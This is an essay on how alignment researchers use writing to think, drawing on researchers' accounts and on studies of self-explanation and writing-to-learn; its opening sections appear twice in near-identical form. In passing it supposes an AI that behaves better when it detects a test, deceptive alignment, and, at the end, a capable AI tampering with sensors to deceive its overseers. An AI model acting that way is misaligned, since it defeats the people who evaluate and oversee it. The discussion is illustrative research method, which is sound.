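# Writing as a thinking tool in alignment research

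## What alignment researchers write, and what the writing is for

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Outsiders mostly see the papers and blog posts, but researchers also write a lot that they never publish, such as drafts, dated notes on experiments, shared project documents, and internal memos. Many of them believe that this writing is part of the research, because they find out what they think, or what their results show, only while writing it down. The evidence for that belief is mostly their own accounts of how they work.

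Daniel Tan (2026) gives a fairly typical account in *Notes*, a selection of his short posts on research. He begins a paper with what he calls an infodump, putting every experiment and graph into the document in the order in which he did things, without attempting an argument. Once everything is there, he asks what claims he can make. He then gives each claim a paragraph and each important claim a figure, moves the details to an appendix, and keeps going until someone with minimal context could follow. He reports that by the end he usually realises he has to re-run some experiments or design new ones, so he does that and repeats the process. He already knows each result, having run the experiments himself, but he finds out what they add up to and where they fall short by writing the paper.

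Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up. He is relying on memory and has no comparison with projects he didn't write up. A feeling of understanding can also be mistaken. Nanda gives an example from his own work on a toy model, where he worked out which algorithm the network ought to be using before the key results came in, and felt very confident. Follow-up work found that a different explanation, which drew on the same branch of mathematics, was correct.

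### Empirical and conceptual work

How much a researcher needs writing depends partly on what else can correct their mistakes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge because people have to argue about whether an experiment was good and what it means. But an interpretation of one experiment makes predictions about the next, so bad interpretations tend to be exposed.

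Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment work is like this. Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on models. They test, for example, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, whether an attacker can talk it into ignoring its safety training, or whether some kind of training makes it more deceptive. Someone with a muddled idea about any of these can often run a test overnight and see the result in the morning.

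Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and thought experiment. Researchers describe threats that no current model poses, try to make notions like agency precise, or ask whether an overall plan for safety is coherent. People judge such work by thinking and arguing about it, and then, in Carlsmith's words, "you come to a view, and … that's it". He thinks humans have a pretty weak record at this sort of evaluation, and points to the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics. Some conceptual questions do become testable over time. As models became more capable, researchers could start to test claims about deceptive alignment (roughly, a model behaving well in training while pursuing other ends) that they could previously only discuss.

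Conceptual work, then, depends mostly on the text, because a gap in the argument may show only on the page or in a colleague's reply to it. The case for writing as a thinking tool is weaker in experimental work. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) lists what Perez looks for in collaborators on his highly experimental projects, with rough weights. Getting ideas to work quickly has 70%, high-level direction has 10%, and communicating ideas clearly has 5%. Writing a document to "deconfuse" a team that has lost its direction is one example under high-level direction. Perez keeps documents throughout his own projects, but he still ranks writing well below running the next experiment.

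### Writing to think and writing to tell

A researcher can write to work out what to think or to explain their thinking to someone else, and the same sentences often serve both purposes.

The engineering academic Amanda Simson (2025) describes the first in *On Writing as Thinking*. She argues that we often don't notice when we don't understand something, because we skip the hard part and focus on the parts we know well. So she checks her own draft manuscripts for obscure transitions, big words and unnecessary citations, and treats each as a likely sign of something she hasn't thought through. She considers drafting a form of brainstorming, so a draft that reveals these gaps has served its purpose even if no one else reads it.

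Writing for others has different requirements from writing for oneself. Nanda advises that a paper make one to three specific claims, with rigorous evidence for each, since readers will rarely take away more than a few sentences. The writer has to define terms that the team stopped defining months ago, explain what is new relative to earlier work, give enough detail for someone else to check the results, and leave out or play down most of what happened. The last requirement conflicts most with writing for oneself, because the dead ends that readers don't need are often what the researcher will want to look up three weeks later.

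Still, one document can do both jobs for quite a while. Perez often starts a document when his experiments begin, and adds plots, statistics and observations as the results arrive. He uses it as his own record, as the basis for weekly meetings and as something to point other people to. If it gets too detailed for other people, he makes a cleaner version, but he advises against spending much time on that.

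Tan went further in January 2025 and replaced his private notes with short public comments on the forum LessWrong, one or more a day. After about two weeks he called the experience hugely positive. He could get feedback on half-formed thoughts, upvotes gave him an admittedly noisy signal of what other people found interesting, and he wrote more. I wouldn't rely on this report, because two weeks is a short trial and new habits tend to feel good at first.

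## What alignment researchers write, and what the writing is for

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Outsiders mostly see the researchers' papers and blog posts, but researchers also write a great deal that they never publish, such as drafts, dated notes on experiments, shared project documents, and internal memos. Many of them believe that this writing is part of the research, because they find out what they think, or what their results show, only while writing it down. The evidence for that belief is mostly their own accounts of how they work.

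In *Notes*, a selection of his short posts on research, Daniel Tan (2026) describes how he writes a paper. He starts with what he calls an infodump, putting every experiment and graph into the document in the order he did them, without trying to make an argument. Once everything is there, he asks what claims he can make. He then gives each claim a paragraph and each important claim a figure, moves details to an appendix, and keeps going until someone with minimal context could follow. He reports that by the end he usually realises he has to re-run some experiments or design new ones, so he does that and repeats the process. He already knows each result when he starts writing, but he finds out what the results add up to, and where they fall short, by writing the paper.

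Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he says more bluntly that he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up. Both men rely on memory, and neither offers a comparison with projects he didn't write up. A feeling of understanding can also be mistaken. In his own work on a toy model, Nanda came up with the algorithm he thought the network would use before the key results came in, and felt very confident. Follow-up work found that a different explanation, drawing on the same branch of mathematics, was right.

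### Empirical and conceptual work

How much a researcher needs writing depends partly on what else can correct a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, because people have to argue about whether an experiment was good and what it means. But an interpretation of one experiment makes predictions about the next, so later experiments tend to expose bad interpretations.

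Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment work is like this. Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on models to test, for example, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, or whether an attacker can get around its safety training with prompts. Someone with a muddled idea about either question can often run a test and have a result by morning.

Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and thought experiment. Researchers describe threats that nobody can test for yet, try to make notions like agency precise, or ask whether an overall plan for safety is coherent. People can judge such work by thinking and arguing about it, and then, in Carlsmith's words, "you come to a view, and … that's it". He considers the human record at this sort of evaluation pretty weak, and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism.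 Some conceptual claims do later become testable. As models became more capable, researchers could start to test claims about deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other ends) that they could previously only discuss.

In conceptual work, then, writing is the main way to check the argument. A gap will show up in the text or in a colleague's reply, and may not show up anywhere else.

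The case for writing as a thinking tool is weaker for experimental work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) lists what he looks for in collaborators on his highly experimental projects, with rough weights. He gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, 10% to high-level direction, and 5% to communicating ideas clearly. One of his examples of high-level direction is writing a document to "deconfuse" a team that has lost its direction. Perez keeps documents throughout his own projects, but he still ranks writing far behind running the next experiment.

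### Writing to think and writing to tell

A researcher can write to work out what to think or to tell somebody else. These are separate purposes, though the same sentences often serve both.

Amanda Simson, an engineering academic, describes the first in *On Writing as Thinking* (2025). She argues that we often don't notice when we don't understand something, because our attention skips the hard part and goes to the parts we know well. So she reads her own draft manuscripts for obscure transitions, big words and ineffective citations, where she expects to find the interesting problems. She treats the draft as a brainstorming activity, and it can serve that purpose even if no one else reads it.

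Writing for others has different requirements. Nanda recommends that a paper make one to three specific claims, with rigorous evidence for each, because readers will rarely take away more than a few sentences. The writer has to define terms that the team stopped defining months ago, explain what is new relative to earlier work, give enough detail for someone else to check the results, and leave out or play down much of the rest. The two purposes conflict most over this last step, because the dead ends that readers don't need are often what the researcher will want to look up three weeks later.

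Still, one document can serve both purposes for quite a while. Perez often starts a document when his experiments start running, and adds plots, statistics and his own observations as the results arrive. He uses it as a record for himself, as material for weekly meetings and as a reference for other people. If it gets too detailed for them, he may make a cleaner version, but he advises against spending much time on that.

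In January 2025, Tan went further and replaced his private notes with short daily public comments on the forum LessWrong. After about two weeks, he called the experience hugely positive. Other people could respond to his half-formed thoughts, upvotes gave him a noisy signal of what they found interesting, and he wrote more. But two weeks is a short trial, and he may have liked the habit partly because it was new.

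Writing that helps the writer think can be hard on the reader. Nicky Case (2024) opens *Research notes Oct 2024*, a "notes-dump" on several alignment projects, by apologising that it will be wordier, sloppier and more technical than Case's usual writing, and promises something more accessible if any of the projects succeeds. As the teaching slides *The text sits between two ways of seeing the world* put it, a draft that helped its writer think "may not yet help readers read". In *Why I am writing 30 posts in 30 days*, a doctoral researcher in AI safety explains that subscribers to an existing newsletter came for fleshed-out views, so the lower-stakes writing went to a second one.

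Thinking about future readers can also distort the research before there is anything to report, which is probably worse. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, warns researchers against treating conference acceptance as the main goal from the start. Researchers who do so begin to choose questions that look good over questions that matter, and to collect the kind of evidence that reviewers like.

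### The stages of a project and the documents that go with them

In the same post, Nanda divides research into four stages, each with its own aim. He wrote the post for people in mechanistic interpretability and hopes it will also apply to other empirical work with fast feedback. MAIA's *Week 8*, the final session of a course for newcomers to AI safety, teaches the last three stages as part of the empirical research workflow.

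The first stage, ideation, is choosing a problem. A researcher can search for one for a long time or get one from a mentor. Nanda doesn't name a document for this stage, but a short text arguing that the problem is worth the team's time would belong here.

The aim of exploration is to gain information. A researcher might start with only a broad question, such as "what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning?", and try many quick experiments to see what turns up. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and feel bad that they don't. He recommends keeping a document of particularly interesting results, because connections are easier to spot when the results are side by side.

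Understanding begins once the researcher has hypotheses definite enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would show them true or false. Nanda first describes its aim as convincing yourself of a key hypothesis, and later, more safely, as gaining evidence for and against it.

The working document *Alignment drift* is one example of writing at this stage. It describes a simple experiment, which is to fine-tune a Llama model on generic data and measure its misalignment throughout training to see whether the misalignment increases. It then gives reasons why a positive result might mislead. One is that the training may have "fried" the model, meaning that its general capabilities have collapsed, so the author looks for a way to check for that too. The author wrote the plan for their own use, but a note at the top also offers it to novice engineers on similar projects to learn from.

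Distillation is the stage in which researchers reduce their findings to a few claims with the evidence for each. Nanda describes the aim as "concise, rigorous truth that you can communicate to the world". He sets a higher standard here than for convincing yourself, because readers are more sceptical and haven't seen what you have seen. He thinks a blog post will do as well as a paper. Writers at this stage sometimes discover that things are much messier than they thought and have to go back to the understanding stage, or even to exploration, which Nanda considers normal.

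Five kinds of document recur across these stages. Researchers write a draft to find out what they think, before the text is ready for readers. As they work, they keep a research log, a dated record of what they tried, expected, saw and concluded. A running document is one that a team adds to throughout a project. A memo is a self-contained internal text that argues for a view or a decision. A write-up presents results to people who did not do the work, as an internal note, a post or a paper.

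| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Usually one person | The writer, perhaps a trusted colleague | At any stage, when the writer is unsure what to think | What do I believe here, and does it hold up? |
| Research log | Whoever is doing the work | The same person later, sometimes a supervisor | As the work happens, mostly in exploration and understanding | What did I try, what did I expect, and what happened? |
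| Running document | The whole team | The team, including people who join late | From the start of the project to the end | Where do we stand, and what comes next? |
| Memo | One person or a small group | Colleagues who have a choice to make | Often in ideation, or when a project may need to change course | What should we think or do, and why? |
| Write-up | The people who did the work | People who did not | In distillation, with rougher versions earlier | What did we find, and how good is the evidence? |

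In practice, one file can span several rows. Perez's document starts as a log, serves as a running document once the weekly meetings depend on it, and becomes an internal write-up when he cleans it up. Conceptual projects also fit the stages only loosely, because a researcher who works by argument may be drafting from the first day.

### Why it matters in this field

Researchers in most fields would recognise all this, but alignment has features that raise the stakes, the biggest being its lack of agreed tests. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose judgement should count as expert. John Wentworth, a theorist who works on agency, goes further in *The Plan* and calls the field fundamentally confused, meaning that researchers lack the right frames and don't know which questions matter most. Empirical researchers have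 some of the same difficulty. In notes from a workshop on metacognition, Tan records the claim that alignment research is hard by default and that its empirical feedback loops may not be great.

When evidence is slow to expose an idea's flaws, researchers need other people to point them out, and people can only criticize ideas they have seen or heard. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa looks back on a theoretical project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team had held back its ideas for fear that they would spread and speed up AI capabilities progress at OpenAI. Kwa came to think that there was too little evidence for this fear and that the team should have shared more. When the team did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's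 ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists. This criticism came from a conversation, so the example is evidence for sharing ideas in general, and a memo would have been one way to share them sooner.

Projects are also short. *Othello GPT 1* (2025) reports an interpretability sprint on a model trained to play the board game Othello, with the main work taking 16 hours over two days. Nanda got the core results of a project on a similar model in about 20 hours, and remarked in the discussion under *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* that writing them up took a month of spare time. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, partly because writing reveals missing experiments. Since the write-up can take longer than the experiments, it matters a lot in practice whether writing improves the research or only presents it.

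Many alignment researchers are new to the field. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with ideas from 28 human researchers described as experienced, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. They were recruited for one comparison and may not represent the field, but the figure gives some sense of what counts as experienced in it. Carlsmith likewise calls alignment a young field without many experts who can give feedback.

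For newcomers, much of the value of writing is that a more experienced person can see what they are doing. Perez asks junior collaborators to post an update after every full day of work, covering what they did last, what they plan next and what is holding them up. Without these updates, he would have to rely mainly on the weekly meeting to notice that someone has gone wrong. He also wants each message to include the full context of the experiment, because one or two missing details often make a result impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours.

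## How writing exposes gaps in understanding, and the evidence that it does

Researchers who recommend writing usually mention something they discovered by doing it. Tan finds experiments he has to re-run, and Simson finds parts of a topic she had skipped over. Several explanations of why this happens differ on which part of writing exposes these problems, and so on whether a conversation or a whiteboard would have worked just as well.

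### One claim through four drafts

Suppose a researcher running safety tests on a language model comes to believe that "the model knows it is being tested". She can discuss this belief with colleagues for weeks without settling what it means, because each of them supplies their own meaning. Eventually she writes, "The model knows it is being tested, so its good behaviour in our tests tells us little."

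This may help because writing a sentence makes her choose between vague alternatives, provided she refuses to accept a vague word. Her "knows" could mean that the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, or that it would answer correctly if asked whether the conversation was a test. It could also mean that the activity inside the network differs between tests and ordinary use, or only that the model behaves better in tests. Each reading calls for a different experiment, and some could be true while others are false. Andy Matuschak writes in *Writing forces sharper understanding*, a note on his own working methods, that "it's hard to summarize something you don't sharply understand". She could have kept "knows" and moved on, but in her second draft, she writes: "In its written reasoning, the model often remarks that the situation looks like a test."

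A page also holds more than a person can keep in mind at once. A researcher may have read dozens of transcripts without ever comparing them. When she lists the ones in which the model mentions a test and notes how it behaved in each, she may find several in which it writes that this is probably a test and then misbehaves anyway. Nanda recommends keeping interesting results side by side for much the same reason. A table would provide this benefit too, since it has little to do with prose.

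Putting an argument in order can show that a step is missing. Her second draft begins with what the model writes about tests, and she still wants to conclude that she can learn little from good behaviour in tests. To reach that conclusion, she needs the claim that noticing a test changes what the model does. She has no evidence for that, and her list of transcripts gives her some reason to doubt it. So she states the missing step in her third draft: "The model refuses harmful requests more often when there are signs that it is in a test."

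The last explanation is that the writer imagines a reader who asks questions. A sceptical colleague would want to know what counts as a sign. They might point out that harmful requests in tests are often more blatant than real ones, which could explain the extra refusals by itself. They would probably also ask what result would change her mind. Her fourth draft tries to answer them:

"We will give the model 1,000 harmful requests twice, once unchanged and once with an added line saying that the conversation is part of an evaluation. We expect the refusal rate to be at least 10 percentage points higher with the line. If the difference is under 3 points, we will drop the claim. If it is between 3 and 10 points, we will leave the claim open."

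She can test this statement, but it claims much less than the first draft did. A positive result would show only that an explicit announcement affects refusals. She would need another experiment to show that the model detects tests that nobody has announced, such as asking it to sort unlabelled transcripts into tests and real conversations. The model might sort them well and still behave the same way in both. She has learned all this before collecting new data, but she still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

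### Three theories of what writers do

Linda Flower and John Hayes published an influential model of the writing process in 1981. They asked people to think aloud while writing, then analysed the transcripts. They described three processes that writers constantly switch between, whereas teachers at the time often described writing as a series of stages, with planning first, then writing, then revising. Planning covers generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means putting ideas into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating and changing what is there, and it can interrupt the other two.

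In this model of writing, the text written so far becomes part of the problem the writer is responding to, and writers change their goals because of what they learn while writing. The researcher in the example set out to defend a claim about what an AI model knows and ended up wanting to count refusals. The writing model allows for such changes, but it includes no estimate of how often the new goal is better than the old one.

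Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia argued in 1987 that many writers do little to rework their ideas as they write. In what they called knowledge-telling, the writer uses the topic and type of text as cues to recall something relevant, checks that it fits, writes it down, and uses it as a cue for the next thing. The result can be readable, but the writer's beliefs change little. In knowledge-transforming, the writer works out what to believe while working out how to explain it to the reader, and difficulties with either raise questions about the other. For example, a researcher who can't write a clear sentence about how a model "knows" something has to reconsider what she thinks is happening.

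Bereiter and Scardamalia linked knowledge-telling mainly with children and novices, but skilled writers use it too when the task is routine. A daily update listing which experiments ran would mostly be knowledge-telling. It could still be a useful record, but on this theory its author would probably discover little by writing it.

David Galbraith thinks the knowledge-transforming model doesn't explain where new ideas come from, because it describes writers selecting and rearranging ideas they can already call to mind. In his account, a person's knowledge of a topic is a network of associations, and only some of it exists as ready-made ideas. Writing a sentence combines parts of the network into a formulation that may be new to the writer. The sentence usually captures only part of what they had in mind, so they write another to supply what the first left out. After a few sentences, they may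 have said something they never planned to say.

Galbraith expects this to work best when writers follow their own sense of the topic, and less well when they fit each sentence to an outline or an audience. He still sees a role for planning, as a separate process that organises the text. But his theory suggests that writers can start imagining a sceptical colleague too early. In Bereiter and Scardamalia's theory, thinking about the reader is more helpful, because trouble explaining something makes the writer reconsider the content. To test his own view, Galbraith asked students to list their ideas before and after writing and to rate how much they felt they knew. Research on explanation has shown that people's sense of how much they know is unreliable.

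### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

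Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers later used data from two of the studies to calculate an effect size of d = 0.49, a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) attributes the illusion to properties that only explanatory knowledge has.

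One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel they understand Bluetooth. The sentence "The model knows it is being tested" can lead to the same mistake, because it describes what the model seems to do but sounds like an explanation of how the model does it. Easy access to answers may be another cause. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system.

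Education doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating how well they understand a subject. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If that result extends to researchers, they would need to be most careful with the subjects they know best.

Gaviria and Corredor also ran an experiment that bears a little on working memory. They varied the load on students' memory while the students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, and analysed results from 255 students. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, but in an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion. This is a hint at most, and it concerns how people form the first rating. The experiment didn't compare people who could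 write things down with people who couldn't.

Trying to explain one thing can make people less confident that they understand other things too, so a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean they have found a specific gap in their knowledge. In the first experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 online participants rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then re-rated all six. Their ratings fell for the device they had tried to explain and for the other five.

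The second experiment, with 327 participants, added a comparison group who typed out a description of a room instead of explaining a device. This group's ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of the people who gave explanations, so part of the usual effect may come from asking the same question twice. For the device that people had explained, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = .046, where the usual cut-off is .05). The difference was clearer for the devices they hadn't explained, perhaps partly because each person re-rated five of those and only one that they had explained, which makes the average for the unexplained devices more stable.

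In the third experiment, Meyers and colleagues asked 264 people about devices, natural phenomena such as snow and earthquakes, and political questions such as the effects of trade with China. Here too, trying to explain a topic in one subject lowered people's ratings of their understanding of topics in other subjects. For example, after trying to explain how snow forms, people rated their understanding of zippers lower.

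These results weaken the most natural argument from the illusion to the value of writing in research. They support the claim that trying to explain something makes people modestly less confident, on average. But a researcher wants to find the specific step missing from her argument, and feeling less confident doesn't identify it. Writing out her explanation might reveal the missing step, but the ratings don't measure whether it does.

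General humility may still be useful. In earlier work, the same laboratory found that people who had just failed to explain something moved their opinions on economic issues further towards the consensus of economists than towards that of the public, even when they had been explaining something unrelated, such as helicopters. But one failure doesn't seem to remove people's overconfidence permanently. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a paper from Lehigh University, reports that a second session of explaining can lower people's ratings of their own understanding by more than the first did.

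### Explaining to oneself

Research on self-explanation measures whether people do better on a test afterwards, which is more useful than measuring their confidence. Michelene Chi and colleagues began in 1989 by asking eight college students to explain worked physics examples to themselves as they studied. The four who later solved problems best scored 82% on average and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four scored 46% and had given 2.8. This doesn't show that explaining caused the higher scores, because the stronger students may simply have had more to say.

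In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system and explain what they understood by each sentence after reading it. Ten others read the passage twice, so that both groups would spend roughly the same time on it. All the students took tests before and after.

This study is especially relevant to research because it tested whether students could work out connections the textbook left out. Textbooks omit many of these, and this one described the valves in veins without saying why the pulmonary vein has none. Some questions asked only for what the text stated, while others required students to have worked out a missing connection. The students who explained improved more than those who reread. Among the students who explained, those who did so most all ended up with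 a correct picture of how the system works, while many of the others did not. That last comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study, since nobody assigned students to explain a lot or a little. The students also spoke their explanations, so the experiment is evidence for explaining but not for writing in particular.

Many more experiments followed. In *Inducing Self-Explanation*, Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports and found an average benefit of g = 0.55 from prompting people to explain. (Hedges' g is on the same scale as d but corrects for small samples.) The British Psychological Society notes in its account of the meta-analysis that the explanations were usually written and only sometimes spoken. This makes the evidence more relevant to research writing, although answering a prompt in a few lines is still very different from writing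 a draft or a memo.

The benefit varied with what the prompt asked for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, lists the averages:

| What learners had to do | Average effect (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justify for another person | 0.43 | 8 |
| Reflect on their own thinking | 0.19 | 3 |

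Justifying something for another person helped about as much as justifying it with no one in mind. If explanation were useful largely because people imagine a reader, we would expect those two rows to differ. The comparison is loose because these are averages over different studies with different tasks, and a pupil's imagined listener is probably gentler than a sceptical colleague. But the figures don't support the idea that an audience adds much.

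Explaining to real people also seems to help. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics and computer science. Students who gave elaborate explanations tended to do better, while those who received them mostly didn't. This is again a correlation, and better students may do more of the explaining. But it fits Chi and colleagues' view that any activity in which learners construct something for themselves, such as drawing a diagram, might help to some degree. If they are right, a researcher who talks through a result with a colleague may get much of the benefit before writing anything.

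### Writing in the classroom

Educational researchers have tested for decades whether pupils learn a subject better when they write about it, an approach called writing-to-learn. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined the results of 48 writing-to-learn programmes. On average, writing had a small positive effect on ordinary measures of achievement.

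The effect was larger in programmes that lasted longer and in those that prompted pupils to think about their own understanding. It was smaller in grades 6 to 8 and when the writing assignments were longer. The result for longer assignments suggests that more writing doesn't always mean more thinking, though pupils may just have been tired or had less time for other work.

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and stricter rules. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), they included 56 experiments and quasi-experiments (which compare groups without random assignment), with 6,235 primary and secondary pupils. They excluded studies that relied on school grades or did not ensure that both groups covered similar content for a similar time.

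The average effect was g = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41), which means an average pupil in the writing groups would score better than about 62% of the pupils in the comparison groups. The benefit is real but modest, and a pupil would find it hard to notice in their own case.

The meta-analysis offers little evidence about which kinds of writing help. According to Clearing House Unterricht, the average effect was 0.42 for argumentative texts and 0.34 for informational ones, but the first figure comes from only seven studies and has a confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.67. Graham and his co-authors found no statistically significant differences between types of writing, school subjects or age groups. They also could not confirm the earlier finding about prompts to reflect on one's own understanding, although the results pointed in the same direction. With 56 studies, they could easily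 have missed moderate differences.

The effects can look large in an individual study. Hand, Hohenshell and Prain had 73 tenth-graders write a 500-word textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger students. Half of the classes then wrote a newspaper article that developed their ideas further, while the others copied from the board or did worksheets for the same amount of time. The two groups had done equally well on a test after the first article. After the second, the students who had written both scored 0.70 standard deviations higher than the others, and eight weeks later they scored 1.09 higher.

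This is the closest example here to a researcher redrafting a result for a new audience, and the benefit lasted. But each group had only two classes, so a good teacher or a bad week could explain some of the difference. Both groups also received feedback on their writing, and the pupils who wrote twice had more feedback to learn from. The average over all 56 studies is a much safer guide than the most impressive single study.

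### From pupils to researchers

The pupils in these experiments were learning established material from correct textbook passages, and the researchers could mark their answers. A pupil who notices a gap can usually fill it by rereading the text or thinking a little harder. An alignment researcher's gap may be something that nobody knows, and filling it could take three months of experiments. She may also fill it with a plausible mistake, and she has no answer key to check it against.

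The alternatives to writing also differ. In 73% of the studies that Graham and his co-authors collected, the comparison group had some other kind of lesson with no writing. A researcher has to choose between spending an afternoon writing and spending it running another experiment or arguing with a colleague. An average benefit over other lessons doesn't show which she should choose.

It is uncertain whether scientists have the illusion of explanatory depth to the same degree as lay people. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and mentions recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the illusion affects scientific thinking too. It draws on Keil's experiments with ordinary people,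 so it gives a reason to look for the illusion among scientists but doesn't show how common it is there.

If scientists do have it, prose may not be the best remedy. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before they see the data, and formal modelling, in which they state a theory as mathematics or code. Both involve writing, but they make it harder to stay vague. The fourth draft about the model and its tests is close to a preregistration, and much of its value comes from its numbers. The researcher could have written three elegant pages about what it means for a model to know something without committing herself to any numbers.

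Studies of working scientists' writing are mostly of individual cases. The historian Frederic Holmes examined successive drafts of papers by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and argued in 1987 that Lavoisier developed some of his ideas while writing them. Such drafts are better evidence than memory because they can show how an idea changed between versions. But they can't rule out that Lavoisier would have reached the same ideas by talking to a colleague or going back to the laboratory.

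A controlled trial could address that, but neither of the writing-to-learn meta-analyses includes one with working researchers. Such a trial would need many researchers with comparable problems, some of whom agreed not to write about theirs, and judges who could agree on which group had done better research. In alignment, finding such judges may be harder than finding the researchers, given the disagreements about quality that Carlsmith describes.

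## Drafting an argument in order to reach a view

Without such a trial, a researcher who wants to reach a view by writing mostly has to borrow someone else's routine. Two people have described theirs in enough detail to copy. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains in *Learning By Writing* how he defends a claim before he knows much about it and then reads to find out where he is wrong. Paul Christiano, a theorist and founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains in *My research methodology* (2021) how he proposes a way to train a safe AI system and then writes a story in which it goes badly.

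### Defending a claim too early

Karnofsky starts by choosing a claim that would matter if true and that he has no concrete reason to dismiss. His example is the claim that life has gotten gradually, consistently better over human history. He reads one to three of the most prominent pieces on each side and talks to a few people who know more than he does.

Then he writes down a hypothesis and defends it, long before he feels qualified to have one. In this case he wrote that life had improved throughout history, that the best data came from the last few hundred years, and that hunter-gatherers had been very violent, which fitted the trend. He states the view boldly, lists the best counterarguments and tries to rebut them, which by his account "generally fails almost immediately".

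So he lists the weaknesses. All his charts came from books that might have left out charts showing the opposite. He had only skimmed the critics of the claim about violence. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good.

He picks the weakness most likely to change his main claim and reads about that, skipping around in books and papers for a solid reason to change his mind. He writes before he reads so that he can choose his reading this way. Whether life has got better is a separate question for every measure and period, and someone who tried to understand both sides of each could read forever. Once he had written that a huge number of charts showed recent improvement, he could see that checking any one of them would make little difference, and that he would learn more by going further back in time or looking for a different collection of charts.

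As soon as the reading changes his view, he stops and restates it. Sometimes he argues the opposite side without being convinced of it. In this case, he wrote that hunter-gatherers had good gender relations and mental health, that agriculture ruined both, and that people had been recovering ever since. He now thinks both versions were wrong. After several more rounds of reading and restating his view, he concluded that hunter-gatherers were violent, but that violence probably got worse after agriculture before it declined.

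When he can no longer easily find flaws in his own argument, he asks other people to try, starting with people he knows and moving on to experts and the public. He publishes because he has run out of problems he can easily find, and doesn't take that as a sign that the piece is right.

Karnofsky thinks always having a hypothesis is probably the main difference between learning efficiently and reading a lot but retaining little. Like Tan and Nanda, he is describing his own habits and offers no comparison.

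### Two rounds on an alignment question

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people could stop a capable AI system from deceiving them about what it has done. After a little reading, she writes:

"If we watch the system through enough independent sensors, it won't be able to fool us, because it would have to tamper with all of them at once."

She then lists the problems with this. She has assumed that tampering with twenty sensors is much harder than tampering with one, even for a system that plans far better than she does. She also hasn't said who will interpret the readings, and she hasn't read anyone who disagrees.

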